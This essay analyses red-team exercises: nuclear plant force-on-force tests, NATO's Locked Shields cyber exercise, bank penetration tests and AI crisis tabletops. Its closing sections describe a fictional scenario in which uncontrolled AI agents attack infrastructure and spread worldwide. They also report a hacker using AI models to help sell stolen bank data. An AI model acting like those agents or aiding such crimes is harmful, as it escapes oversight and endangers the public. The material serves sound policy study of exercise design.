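According to a background paper by the NRC staff, inspectors spend two separate weeks at the plant, with two weeks in between. In the first week, they tour the plant, study its written defence plan and test the plan against a series of attacks in tabletop drills, using a model of the site. They then write attack scenarios aimed at the plan's weak points, with advice from serving members of the US Special Operations Command. The mock attackers turn each scenario into a detailed mission plan, which the inspectors approve, and rehearse it. Some of the plant's managers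 also see the mission plan, because they have to prepare the controllers. These managers can challenge anything they consider unrealistic, too vague or beyond what the rules allow an attacker to do.

The mock attack takes place in the second week. One guard force defends against it while another, armed with live weapons, protects the plant. Lasers and sensors register the hits, as at Fort Irwin. The inspectors then give one of four verdicts. The table lists these alongside the 2025 totals from NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*.

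| Verdict | What happened | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the approved defence plan and protected the target set | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of the target set but not all of it | 1 |
| Ineffective | The defence plan failed to protect the target set | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise so much that the inspectors could not determine the outcome | 0 |

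These 33 exercises took place during 18 inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a factory that handles highly enriched uranium. Bad weather stopped two more exercises, and a lapse in government funding stopped another.

### What the attackers may decide

The NRC fixes most of what an opponent could otherwise choose. The goal at a power plant is always sabotage, the inspectors choose the target set, and regulations cap the attackers' numbers and weapons. The approved mission plan sets the line of attack, and both sides know the date in advance. The fight itself is unscripted. Nobody decides the result beforehand, the attackers try to win, and the guards are not supposed to know where the attack will come from.

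Inspectors scout the site for the mock attackers by walking it and reading its plans and old inspection reports, so they probably know more about its weak points than most real attackers would. This makes the mock attack a harder test than it may sound. But once the assault has begun, the attackers have to carry out an approved plan, even if they notice an unguarded door elsewhere.

Advance notice helps the guards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, observed three inspections for a 2006 report. At the time, plants learned the date 8 to 12 weeks ahead, and the attackers usually struck soon after the agreed exercise period began. At one site, an employee's gestures during a safety walk may have revealed that evening's targets. At another, guards could see the attackers taking up their starting positions.

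A plant needs some notice to bring in a second guard force and to run the exercise safely. As a result, the exercise tests people who are expecting an attack. It could not have revealed the lapse described in GAO's earlier report, from 2003, in which an inspector found a guard asleep on duty for more than half an hour.

### An attacker defined by regulation

The attackers' capabilities have to be capped, since nobody expects a company's guards to defeat an army. The cap, called the design-basis threat, specifies the numbers, weapons and tactics of an attacker that regulations require a plant to be able to defeat. The details are secret, but the attacks GAO watched included a vehicle bomb, explosives and a passive insider, an employee who helps the attackers only by giving them information.

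The cap has to reflect both how strong terrorists might be and how strong a force the government can fairly ask private guards to stop. When the NRC raised the threat that plants had to defend against in 2003, its threat analysts asked the industry to comment on a draft while they were still studying the intelligence. GAO found that the analysts made changes the industry had recommended, although the intelligence had not changed. The commissioners then removed two weapons that their staff had wanted to include, and gave no reason in the memo announcing the decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's (2006) summary, GAO thought the changes appeared to be based on what the industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against.

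The NRC replied that it had consulted the industry early to save time after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that detailed criteria could limit the commissioners' discretion. Asking companies what a defence would cost is sensible, but lowering the cap on the assumed threat makes every plant look safer without changing anything on site. GAO was therefore right to want one office to assess the threat and another to hear from the industry.

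Knowing the maximum number of attackers can also change how the guards fight. At one plant, GAO watched them leave their outdoor bullet-resistant posts for positions inside the buildings once they had accounted for as many attackers as the design-basis threat contains. This left the gap that the attackers had made in the perimeter uncovered, though a real enemy might have brought more people.

The cap excludes some dangers. Edwin Lyman (2026) points out in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that the agency has never required plants to defend against attack by jets or drones. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has pressed for stricter security for more than two decades.

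The NRC has considered letting plants train against a larger force than its rules require. In the first annual report on the exercises, its chairman, Diaz (2006), described a voluntary option for plants that had clearly won their first two exercises to use the third this way. One site had already trained against growing numbers of attackers with better weapons. The option is a good idea, because an "effective" verdict doesn't show whether the guards won easily or barely. But in 2014 the NRC cut its exercises from three per inspection to two, which removed the third exercise the option depended on.

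### The record since 1991

By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. According to Lyman, the mock attackers had achieved a simulated meltdown at 27 of those 57, or 47%, although the owners had strengthened their defences beforehand.

In a 2003 report, GAO reviewed all 80 inspections from 1991 to 2001. Plants had up to 12 months' notice, and at least 45 of them gave their guards extra training or added guards, barriers or firing positions. They could send the extra guards home after the inspectors left. Of those 45 plants, 22% lost at least one exercise, compared with 54% of the other 35. The true difference may be larger, because many of the other 35 probably had extra guards that nobody reported. An NRC official told GAO that in 52 of the first 55 inspections, plants had used more guards than their security plans provided for, on average 80% more.

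The attackers in those years were also weak. They were off-duty guards and managers who had not been trained to attack, and GAO noted that some may have wanted the defenders to win. A plant that lost to them would probably have struggled to stop trained terrorists.

The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. GAO's percentages amount to defeats in 29 of 80 inspections, which would leave only two defeats among the 23 inspections outside Lyman's count. Either the plants improved very fast or the counts define failure differently. The NRC (2003) complained to Congress that GAO's report misrepresented the high level of security and failed to recognise substantial improvements.

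The NRC suspended the exercises after 11 September 2001. In November 2004 it began a redesigned programme, inspecting each plant every three years instead of about every eight. Plant defenders have rarely lost to the mock attackers in recent exercises.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective exercises | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

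The 2025 defeats occurred at no more than two of 18 sites, or 11%, compared with 47% in the 1990s. Lyman puts the usual rate at 5% to 10% of the plants tested each year and accepts that security has improved significantly.

### Better security or an easier test?

The test became harder in several ways while the failure rate fell. The attackers now train to NRC standards for fitness and methods of attack. The 2003 design-basis threat includes more attackers and a bigger vehicle bomb. Lasers have replaced dummy weapons, which required controllers to estimate who had hit whom. Since November 2000, plants have not been allowed to add guards or barriers just for the test. Plants should have lost more often if their defences had stayed the same.

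The four plants that GAO visited for its 2006 report had all added cameras, barriers, bullet-resistant posts and guards. GAO also followed one plant through an inspection and a repeat inspection. In the first, attackers got inside the fence in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, although problems with the equipment and the controllers left it unclear whether the guards had already "shot" them. The owner told GAO that it then spent $37 million in six months. It raised the guard posts that had stood at ground level, demolished buildings that could hide attackers and put more guards near the vital equipment. When the inspectors came back, the guards defended the plant adequately. A scripted drill probably would not have led the company to spend so much so quickly.

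Some of the fall probably comes from an easier or more familiar test. Plants have been through seven three-year cycles and know the format well. An inspection typically had three exercises in 2005 and two in 2025, so a plant had fewer chances to lose. The exercise also ends when the guards stop the attack. In several that GAO watched, this happened early, so the inner defences went untested. The industry's trade association suggested letting the attackers go on to challenge each layer in turn.

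The plants have probably become much better at defeating the attack that the regulations describe. The record is weaker evidence of how they would handle an attack on an ordinary night or by a larger group. The NRC staff wrote in 2026 that the exercises still expose weaknesses that inspectors cannot readily see in security plans, even at plants that have been through several inspections. In one example, guards needed to move and identify targets better to avoid shooting one another.

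### Who should own the red team?

In 2003 the NRC needed better mock attackers and considered several ways to find them. Forming its own team would have required hiring about 40 people. The NRC's staff preferred a team recruited by the industry and held to NRC standards, partly because its members would return to their plants after two or three years and teach the guards there what they had learned. The commissioners agreed. In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, gave the contract to Wackenhut, a company that already guarded about half the country's nuclear plants.

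Critics immediately said that Wackenhut could deliberately lose to make its own guards look good. One NRC manager also wondered whether it might attack plants guarded by its competitors harder than those it guarded itself. In *Preliminary Observations on Efforts to Improve Security at Nuclear Power Plants*, GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, Wells (2004) warned that the arrangement could compromise the integrity of the exercises. Diaz responded for the NRC that the agency itself designed, ran and judged them. About 73% of the attackers were Wackenhut employees, but none attacked a plant where they normally worked, and the attackers' manager did not report to the head of the guard division.

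The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) found these steps reasonable. Its investigators watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign of cheating. But the promises were voluntary, the NRC could not enforce them, and the investigators concluded that nobody could guarantee complete separation between the two sides of the company. They also found that the NRC staff had omitted an offer from the Department of Energy when presenting options to the commissioners. The department, which already used trained attackers to test its own nuclear sites, would probably have hired attackers from a Wackenhut subsidiary that guarded no power plants. This would have reduced the conflict of interest but not removed it.

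Industry representatives feared instead that a permanent team would become so good at attacking plants that it would exceed the design-basis threat. The resident regiment at Fort Irwin has the same advantage of practice, but the objection is stronger when a company has to pass the test, because real terrorists would not have rehearsed at dozens of plants. A regulator that wants to find weak points should still prefer the better team.

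The attackers have never been fully independent. Lyman writes that the NRC provided them in the 1990s, but GAO and the inspector general both report that the industry did, sometimes using guards from the plant under attack. The industry also manages both of today's teams, one belonging to the trade association and the other to two plant owners, Entergy and NextEra. The plants also supply the controllers. At one site in GAO's 2006 report, the controllers were volunteers without a security background, and the NRC partly blamed their training for an inconclusive result.

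Who employs the attackers probably matters less than who writes the scenario and who decides which shots count as hits. Attackers would find it hard to lose on purpose while an NRC contractor follows each move, but a scenario writer can quietly send them towards the best-defended part of the plant.

### When a win does not count

Inspectors may rule an exercise "indeterminate" because equipment broke or controllers were careless. They may also do so when the guards stop the attackers, if the guards used methods that the plant's defence plan did not anticipate or that conflict with their training.

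In a hypothetical exercise, a guard leaves an assigned post on a hunch and happens to meet the attackers at the back door. The reactor is safe, but the inspectors have no evidence that the plan works, and the guard on the next shift may not have the same hunch. The NRC approves plans, and a plant must be able to carry out its plan every night with whoever is on duty, so it is reasonable not to give credit for a lucky improvisation.

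The rule limits what the exercise can show about how well guards improvise. The Marines who argue for free play want officers to learn to improvise when a plan fails, and a real attack would almost certainly include something the plan did not cover. Guards who know that the exercise may have to be repeated if they succeed by departing from the plan have a reason to follow it even when it is failing. The NRC could avoid this by giving separate results for the plan and for the actual defence.

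### Cancelled in 1998, written into law in 2005

The results of the mock attacks in the 1990s embarrassed the industry. According to Lyman, the industry pressed the NRC to end the programme, and the NRC did so in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the inspections, filed a formal dissent that August. When senior managers refused to change their minds, the dissenters went to the press, and the publicity forced the NRC to restore the programme. The industry then proposed that plants should run their own exercises while the agency observed. Orrik dismissed this as "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". Lyman believes the NRC would have adopted the proposal if the attacks of 11 September had not happened.

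In 2005 Congress made the exercises a legal requirement. The Commission must evaluate each plant's security at least every three years, and the evaluations must include force-on-force exercises. These must simulate the design-basis threat as fully as practicable, and the Commission must reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the result.

### The decision of April 2026

The industry's trade association asked the NRC in July 2025 to stop running the exercises. In NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a paper of 3 February, the staff instead suggested keeping them but letting plants write the scenarios after inspectors had picked the targets, the directions of attack and the attackers' abilities. They also suggested dropping the words "effective" and "ineffective", and no longer treating a defeat as a violation in itself. They wanted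 two NRC exercises per visit, because a single one might end quickly or test only one narrow line of attack.

The same paper announced new limits on the attackers. The industry was to develop a scoring system that would cap how many elements of the design-basis threat a scenario could combine. Inspectors would no longer stage attacks through "unattended openings", narrow pathways across the security boundary, because these are hard to simulate and give one side an unfair advantage. Other inspections are supposed to check these openings, but a real attacker would look for that kind of advantage.

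According to NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the memo that records the commissioners' 3 April vote, they approved the plant-written scenarios and the end of the old labels but kept one NRC exercise per visit instead of two. They also went much further than the staff had proposed, and directed the NRC to switch to observing a single exercise conducted by the plant itself when the current cycle ends in 2028.

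The Commission gives three main reasons, the first of which is saving resources. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the revised security inspections will take about half the resources, and it cites 25 years of experience to justify the change. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports a fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170 for the mock attacks alone, but in the staff paper those totals cover all the security inspections. A force-on-force inspection now takes about 393 hours, and the staff estimate that it would take 112 to 176 with one exercise, depending on who writes the scenario.

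Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, gave Nuclear News the other arguments. He said that without a verdict, both sides would think more about what they could learn and less about who had won. Plants also know their buildings better than the NRC does, he said, so their scenarios should be more realistic. He added that the agency would still choose the target.

In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026), Lyman calls the future exercises a "stage-managed event" and compares them to professional wrestling. He argues that plants have a conflict of interest when they test themselves, and that this breaches the 2005 law.

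The Army's experience at Fort Irwin supports the argument about learning, which is a serious reason to drop the verdicts. But the NRC could drop them and still send its own attackers, as its staff proposed. Much of the saving in hours also comes from changes that left the NRC in charge. Although plants know their own weak points best, they also have the most reason to avoid testing them.

The NRC staff's own background paper supports Lyman's point about conflicts of interest. It lists three protections: attackers independent of the plant, standard laser equipment from the NRC, and scenarios written by the NRC. None applies when the agency only observes a plant's own exercise. The legal objection is less certain. The law requires the Commission to "conduct" the evaluations, but it also lets the Commission decide which safeguards against conflicts are necessary.

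The public will lose information too. According to the staff paper, the annual report to Congress will have to change because inspectors will no longer give formal verdicts. The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if plants' performance declines, but outsiders will find it much harder to detect a decline without yearly counts of defeats.

The NRC has since gone further in the same direction. In September 2026 Lyman reported that the agency was eliminating the security office it had set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It had also proposed a rule under which a deliberate meltdown as severe as the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 would not count as radiological sabotage if the expected radiation doses to the public stayed within set limits. If the NRC adopts the rule as he describes it, guards will have fewer outcomes to prevent, and an exercise could count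 as a success even if the simulated attack would have ruined the reactor. The NRC staff's plan for handing over the exercises is due by June 2028.

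## Locked Shields: defending networks against live attackers

Attackers in a live-fire cyber exercise, unlike the mock attackers at a nuclear plant, can use real weapons. They attack real software inside a closed training network, so the damage stays there. Locked Shields, the largest of these exercises, is run every year from Tallinn, Estonia, by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE). It began in 2010 with four nations and 60 participants, according to SecurityWeek's *From 60 to 4,000* (2025). CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) puts the 2026 exercise at more than 4,000 people from 41 nations, with 16 defending teams and about 8,000 attacks over two days. That is roughly 500 attacks per team if the attackers spread them evenly.

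Nations usually enter as joint teams. In 2026 Latvia and Singapore's team came first, a team from Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland came second, and France and Sweden's team came third (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, *Locked Shields 2026*, 2026). The exercise director, Dan Ungureanu, warned after the 2025 exercise that high scores "don't directly represent a country's overall cybersecurity readiness", because the teams' make-up and goals change from year to year.

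### Keeping Berylia running

In the scenario, Crimsonia and Berylia are fictional neighbouring island countries in the North Atlantic, and Crimsonia is attacking Berylia. Each blue team plays a rapid reaction team sent to help Berylia defend its networks, and each receives an identical copy of them. Most of the machines are virtual, but parts of the power, water, air-defence and 5G systems are physical devices (Ottis, 2024, *Learning from Cybersecurity Exercises*). The red team and the organisers gather in Tallinn, while the blue teams mostly connect from home.

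The defenders have one day to get to know their network before two days of attacks. *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (Pihelgas, 2019) reports that in 2018 each team looked after 140 machines providing 1,425 services, such as web pages and remote logins. The list of systems has grown since then, and in 2026 it included satellite links, battle management systems and, for the first time, an election system. The defenders may not disconnect anything from the network to protect it, and they may not strike back at the attackers.

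Each team also needs lawyers, press officers and investigators. The organisers send the lawyers legal questions about the incidents, put the press officers through live interviews and a simulated social media storm, and give the investigators files to search for traces of an intruder. Team leaders have to report on the situation at set times and make the kind of decisions a government would face. Some organisers play ordinary office workers, who try to use the systems and complain when something doesn't work.

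### How teams win and lose points

Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė, who helped to organise the exercise, report in *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (2022) that technical work usually accounts for 65% to 75% of the score. Law, public communication and written reports make up the rest. As many points depend on keeping services running as teams can lose to attacks. Without this balance, a team could do well by switching everything off.

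Until 2021 the penalty for downtime was severe. If a service was worth *W* points and ran for a fraction *U* of the exercise, it earned *W* to the power of *U*. A service worth 1,000 points that was down for a tenth of the time earned about 500, while a less important one worth 100 points earned about 63. Pihelgas justifies this by noting that companies commonly expect 99.9% uptime. The organisers have since moved to an S-shaped curve. They assume that users tolerate a short outage, then quickly lose patience, and eventually hardly care whether a service works 5% or 10% of the time. Mäses and colleagues say more research is needed to find out whether real users feel this way.

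Some Prussian officers won war games by exploiting the rules, and some blue teams have tried to do the same. They have set up dummy services that answered the automatic checks but did nothing else, or replaced a working website with static copies of its pages. A team that recognised the scoring computer could allow its connections and block everyone else's, including the attackers'. Pihelgas therefore made the scoring computer change its address every five to ten minutes, vary the time between its checks and look like an ordinary web browser in the logs. The organisers playing office workers provide a second check, because they notice when a shop's website no longer sells anything.

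*Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (Tammsoo, 2026), a master's thesis from Tallinn University of Technology, gives results from the centre's final report on the 2024 exercise. The table compares the average of all 18 teams with the winner and a team labelled F in the thesis. The totals also include small bonuses and penalties.

| | Average | Winner | Team F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost to attacks | −8,938 | −4,658 | −6,361 |
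| Services available and usable | 24,087 | 26,834 | 25,488 |
| Situation and threat reports | 14,251 | 13,989 | 14,714 |
| Forensic investigation | 7,608 | 8,518 | 6,210 |
| Law | 12,226 | 14,478 | 9,511 |
| Public communication | 5,192 | 4,667 | 4,789 |
| Total | 54,246 | 63,053 | 54,003 |

Team F lost far fewer points to attacks than the average team and kept its services in better shape, yet it finished slightly below average, mostly because of its legal work. The average team earned more points from its lawyers' answers than it lost to all attacks combined. About half of the winner's lead over the average came from stopping attacks. The ranking therefore shows which team handled the whole crisis best and is a poor guide to which team defends networks best.

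### How free the attackers are

The scores mean little unless every team faces roughly the same attack. Maennel (2017) writes in *Improving and Measuring Learning Effectiveness at Cyber Defence Exercises* that the red team's task is to conduct "equally balanced attacks" on all the blue teams. Ottis, who has been on the white team throughout the series, says the red team follows a campaign plan written beforehand, with objectives set for particular times. The attackers may use any type of attack to achieve these objectives.

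The red team tries to attack all the blue teams equally. It combines automated tools with manual attacks, and its members can attend workshops beforehand to even out their skills and synchronise their attacks. But Mäses and colleagues concede that "treating all teams equally is impossible", since some attackers are more experienced and can carry out more sophisticated attacks. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) describes a smaller, stricter exercise modelled on Locked Shields, in which professional attackers "carefully followed a predefined attack scenario to equally load the Blue teams".

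The attackers almost certainly know the systems far better than the defenders do. The organisers build the networks and hold a preliminary run about a month before the main exercise. Sixteen teams took part in the March 2026 run (University of Tartu, 2026). The centre also created a yearly exercise, Crossed Swords, partly to prepare the red team. The blue teams plan as if the attackers know every weakness. A member of Team F told Tammsoo that patching 19 out of 20 holes of the most dangerous kind was "effectively the same as not patching any of them".

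It is less clear how far an attacker may depart from the plan to take advantage of one team's mistake. An attacker whose first method fails can presumably try another, since the types of attack are not limited. But if the red team concentrated on the weakest blue team, or abandoned an objective to exploit a bigger weakness elsewhere, the scores would no longer be comparable. Mäses and colleagues describe the same conflict for the tasks organisers set. Adjusting the tasks to each team's performance would help that team learn, but a fair competition needs fixed rules.

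Locked Shields therefore falls near the middle of the scale from scripted to free. The organisers set the attackers' goals, which largely determine the targets, and much of their timing. The attackers choose their methods, and the result of each attack is unscripted. This resembles the mock assaults on nuclear plants, where the attackers follow an approved plan but the fight is unscripted. A plan made in advance can include attacks on every weakness the organisers know about, but it is more likely to miss one that a team creates by accident on the first morning, which a real enemy could exploit.

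In individual fights, attackers and defenders are as free to choose their moves as in any training of this kind. In 2024 the red team took over one team's Linux machine, but a defender still had a session open in the background and used it to regain control. The winning team lost a machine altogether, so it restored the application from a backup on another machine and redirected the traffic there. No one needs dice or an umpire to decide whether a break-in works, because the result depends on the software. The written tasks still depend on human judgment, and even the winning team complained that the grading of its reports was subjective and gave it little idea how to improve.

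### What fair scoring costs

Keeping scores comparable also limits how closely the parts of the exercise can depend on each other. Mäses and colleagues imagine two teams whose press officers are equally good, but one team protects its network much better. If the press officers' tasks arose from what happened on the network, the better defenders would have fewer crises to explain and so fewer chances to earn points. Tasks that share a theme but depend little on the attacks avoid this problem. But a team's lawyers and press officers may then be dealing with a rather different crisis from its engineers.

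The attacks on office workers are partly scripted for simplicity. The red team asks the organisers playing the workers to open malicious files, instead of having to trick them into it. The defenders can still stop what the files do next, but the exercise cannot test whether their colleagues would have been fooled.

One way to free the attackers would be to stop ranking the teams. Scoring always draws objections from blue teams, according to *The Concept of Cyber Defence Exercises (CDX)* (2019), and the European Union's exercise Cyber Europe does without it. In a survey at Locked Shields 2016, 15 of the 17 teams that answered called the event a learning exercise and the other two called it a competition. In 2021 the organisers tried to give teams individual feedback without sharing the overall ranking, but most teams posted their totals in the common chat, so anyone could work it out. The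 organisers could instead keep scoring the planned attacks and set aside a few unscored hours for the red team to choose its own targets.

Giving every team the same attacks does not make the contest equal, because teams choose their own size. Team F had about 118 members in 2024, while another team in Tammsoo's study had about 285.

### Where the defenders go wrong

Defenders in Locked Shields cause much of their own downtime. The red team usually goes after confidential data and tampers with systems first, and leaves attacks meant to knock out services until the final stages, so Mäses and colleagues attribute most downtime to overprotective blue teams. Tammsoo's interviews with members of four teams provide examples from 2024. One team's new security settings blocked remote access to some of its machines, and some of its tools slowed the network. The winning team's web filter blocked legitimate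 connections. Several teams had automated their first half hour or so of work, but the scripts failed because the network had changed or because the teams' own precautions had cut the connection.

Other failures came from poor coordination. The team Tammsoo calls J had a script ready to block attacks through users' computers, but because of a misunderstanding nobody ran it, and the first wave of those attacks got through. The winning team had agreed to remove its web pages' links to outside resources but never did. Some members of Team F hesitated to act without asking a more experienced colleague, which slowed the response. A member of the winning team concluded that threat hunters are of little use without enough ordinary IT staff to fix what they find, because the team ends up with a long list of threats and no time to deal with them.

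All the teams defend the same network, so we can compare their tactics. Team F sealed off each of its web applications, so that an intruder could get no further, rather than trying to patch every hole. The attackers never brought its web servers down, but they defaced pages and stole data, and the team lost 2,150 points to web attacks. Team J also moved its web applications into sealed containers, but it put a filter in front of them and lost only 679 points to such attacks. The filter may explain some of the difference, although Team F also tried one and found it of little use. Team J also had more than twice as many people as Team F and had rehearsed much more.

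Tammsoo interviewed only seven people, from four of the 18 teams, about nine months after the exercise, so the interviews are limited evidence about the exercise as a whole. Two of the four teams finished in the top three, so weaker teams may well have had worse problems. Tammsoo also reviews earlier research, including a study of the 2010 exercise, then called Baltic Cyber Shield. That study combined automatic measurements with observers' reports and surveys, and concluded that no single measure was enough to judge a team. The review also includes a finding that teams whose internal communication broke down failed to report incidents in time and scored worse as a result.

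It is harder to show that teams learn from these exercises than to measure how well they perform. Maennel wrote that the evidence for learning is often anecdotal, and proposed recording five timestamps for each team, from interviews or stored network traffic, to show organisers whether performance improved over time. Mäses and colleagues could not test participants before and after the 2022 exercise. They relied partly on a survey in which 93% of respondents said they would recommend Locked Shields to colleagues, but only about a tenth of the blue-team members replied.

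The exercise is also very short. Max Smeets and Brita Achberger argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Opportunities and Challenges of Military Cyber Exercises* that a few days of highly destructive attacks can give officials the wrong idea of how states behave online. Many real campaigns last for years, and an intruder may install a backdoor and use it only many months later. The red team has no reason to wait like this because it has timed objectives and only two days to meet them.

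Smeets and Achberger add that early versions of the exercise gave extra points to teams that helped each other, but the organisers found cooperation hard to measure and to reconcile with a competition. The 2025 scoring system again rewarded collaboration, so the organisers evidently think the idea is worth trying again.

### AI on both sides

The organisers have been most specific about AI in defence. In 2025 Ungureanu said the centre's internal research would bring it "one step closer to a fully automated Blue Team". Some of this work seems to take place in the preliminary run. Dynatrace, a software supplier whose staff take part, mentions a joint AI research team there from the centre, the Netherlands Defence Academy and the Swiss defence procurement agency, armasuisse, but gives no results. In the best-documented use so far, a modest one, a member of the winning team in 2024 used a language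 model to draft quick replies to the simulated office workers' complaints.

The organisers have been vaguer about using AI to attack. The centre said in 2026 that its partners had helped to bring AI into "key components of the exercise", but didn't say whether the red team was one of them. Automation would make attacks easier to compare, and an AI agent that attacked every team with equal skill would remove the luck of which human attacker a team faces. The fairness problem would return, however, if the agent adapted to each team.

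### Tests on live banks

European banks undergo a test with only one defending team, so it does not have to be fair between teams. The test follows TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published in 2018. Specialists first study which criminals or states threaten the firm and how they operate. A hired red team then imitates them for about three months, attacking the firm's live systems. Only a small control group inside the firm knows about the test, so the ordinary security staff have to notice the attack for themselves. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required such tests, normally at least once every three years, from the banks and other financial firms that regulators select.

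A test like this can find a forgotten server, an employee who opens the wrong attachment or an alarm that nobody reads. Locked Shields cannot, because its networks belong to no real organisation and every defender knows which morning the attack will begin. But the hired attackers must not halt payments or wipe customers' records, so they generally have to stop once they have shown that they could. They cannot show how the bank's staff would cope with two days of failing systems while journalists and ministers demanded answers. They also test one defence at a time, which gives little idea whether another would have worked better. In Locked Shields, the attackers can black out the power grid, and 16 teams each try to keep the same grid running.

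## AI incident exercises held from 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, governments, research institutes and AI companies have rehearsed crises that AI causes or makes worse. Nearly all the exercises they have described publicly are tabletops, much closer to Dark Winter than to Locked Shields. The scenarios involve criminals, hostile states and runaway software, any of which could study the defenders and adapt, but the organisers usually decided beforehand what the attacker would do.

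### FlowGPT and the government that paid for it

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe ran for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played the members of a cabinet.

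The crisis centred on FlowGPT, a fictional "frontier" model, meaning one of the most capable in existence. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company would mean admitting a failure and damaging a national champion. In the first turn, ministers could at least put pressure on that one company. In the second, a competitor appeared with an equally capable model that had few safety constraints and was open-weight, meaning anyone could download it and run it on their own machines. This removed the ministers' leverage, because it is much harder to monitor a model or add safeguards once copies are in circulation.

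The second turn does not seem to have depended on what the officials decided in the first. Shamir and colleagues describe the same rival in all three sessions, so a cabinet would presumably have faced that rival whether or not it had forced FlowGPT's developer to restrict access.

The twist was still well chosen, because criminals who lose access to one model will probably look for another. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports on a hacker who allegedly stole the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers with tools from Chinese-developed models, including DeepSeek. According to the security company CrowdStrike, the hacker then asked Claude Code, made by the American company Anthropic, for help finding places to sell the data. RAND Europe's script included one adaptation that a real attacker might make, but it had no room for others.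 For example, real criminals might have moved on to hospitals if the officials had protected the power grid, and they would have had little reason to switch models if the officials had left FlowGPT alone.

Nobody had agreed beforehand when a run of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national emergency, so the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. This is the best-supported finding because it comes from how the players behaved. The officials also lacked a baseline assessment of how exposed the country's infrastructure was, which made it hard to decide what to protect first. Some of them proposed protections that included simulated attacks on critical systems, a kind of test that a scripted exercise cannot provide.

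Other findings depend more on the exercise's premises. The officials had no trustworthy way to check the developer's account of FlowGPT's risks and knew only what the developer chose to share. There was no FlowGPT to test, so the exercise could hardly have shown otherwise. Real governments could still plausibly face this gap, and they can do something about it, as Britain has by setting up an institute to test models. Shamir and colleagues also report that international negotiations were too slow during the crisis. But the players all sat in the same cabinet, so the slowness probably came from the story or from their own experience of diplomacy. The players judged that specific advice to the organisations most at risk would be more useful than broad warnings or silence. That is sensible, but the exercise did not test it, because nobody was there to receive the advice.

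### Robot Insurgency

RAND had used the same two-turn format in the United States a year earlier. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario over two months starting in spring 2025. It belongs to a series about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term that often means AI that can match people at every intellectual task. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group within the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. They discussed options from their imaginary staffs before recommending a course of action to the president.

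By the committee's first meeting, a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world. The government did not know who was responsible. At its second meeting, a week later in game time, the committee learned that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had launched the attack and that nobody controlled them. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They had no known motives and did not communicate. This is a loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible.

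The players' main difficulty was that each suspect called for a different response. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If rogue AI agents were responsible, they needed China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. The players partly solved this by listing measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and better protecting military communications.

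The players predictably wanted to know the attacker's identity, since the organisers had withheld it. Their finding that the responses were incompatible is more informative, because they had to work that out themselves. They also disagreed about the public's role. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. In all four runs the players wanted to shut down infected systems selectively, but they did not know which ones were most at risk or whether the government could do it. They had nothing better to work from than the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, so they started with that.

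The agents could not respond to any of these measures because RAND had developed both turns beforehand. A committee that recommended isolating data centres at the first meeting would still have learned at the second that the agents had spread worldwide. Scripted events had similarly undone the council's vaccine rationing in Dark Winter. At the end, the facilitator asked the players to reassess their first recommendations using what they had since learned. That can teach people not to settle on a culprit too early, but they can't learn from it whether isolating the data centres would have worked.

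A silent attacker without known motives is also easy to script, because nobody has to write its replies. The players wanted to understand the agents' psychology and find a way to communicate with them, but the exercise contained neither. Their ideas for striking back ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Nobody ruled on what any of these would achieve. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. If so, the agents might also have been reading the committee's plans, but this could not affect the story.

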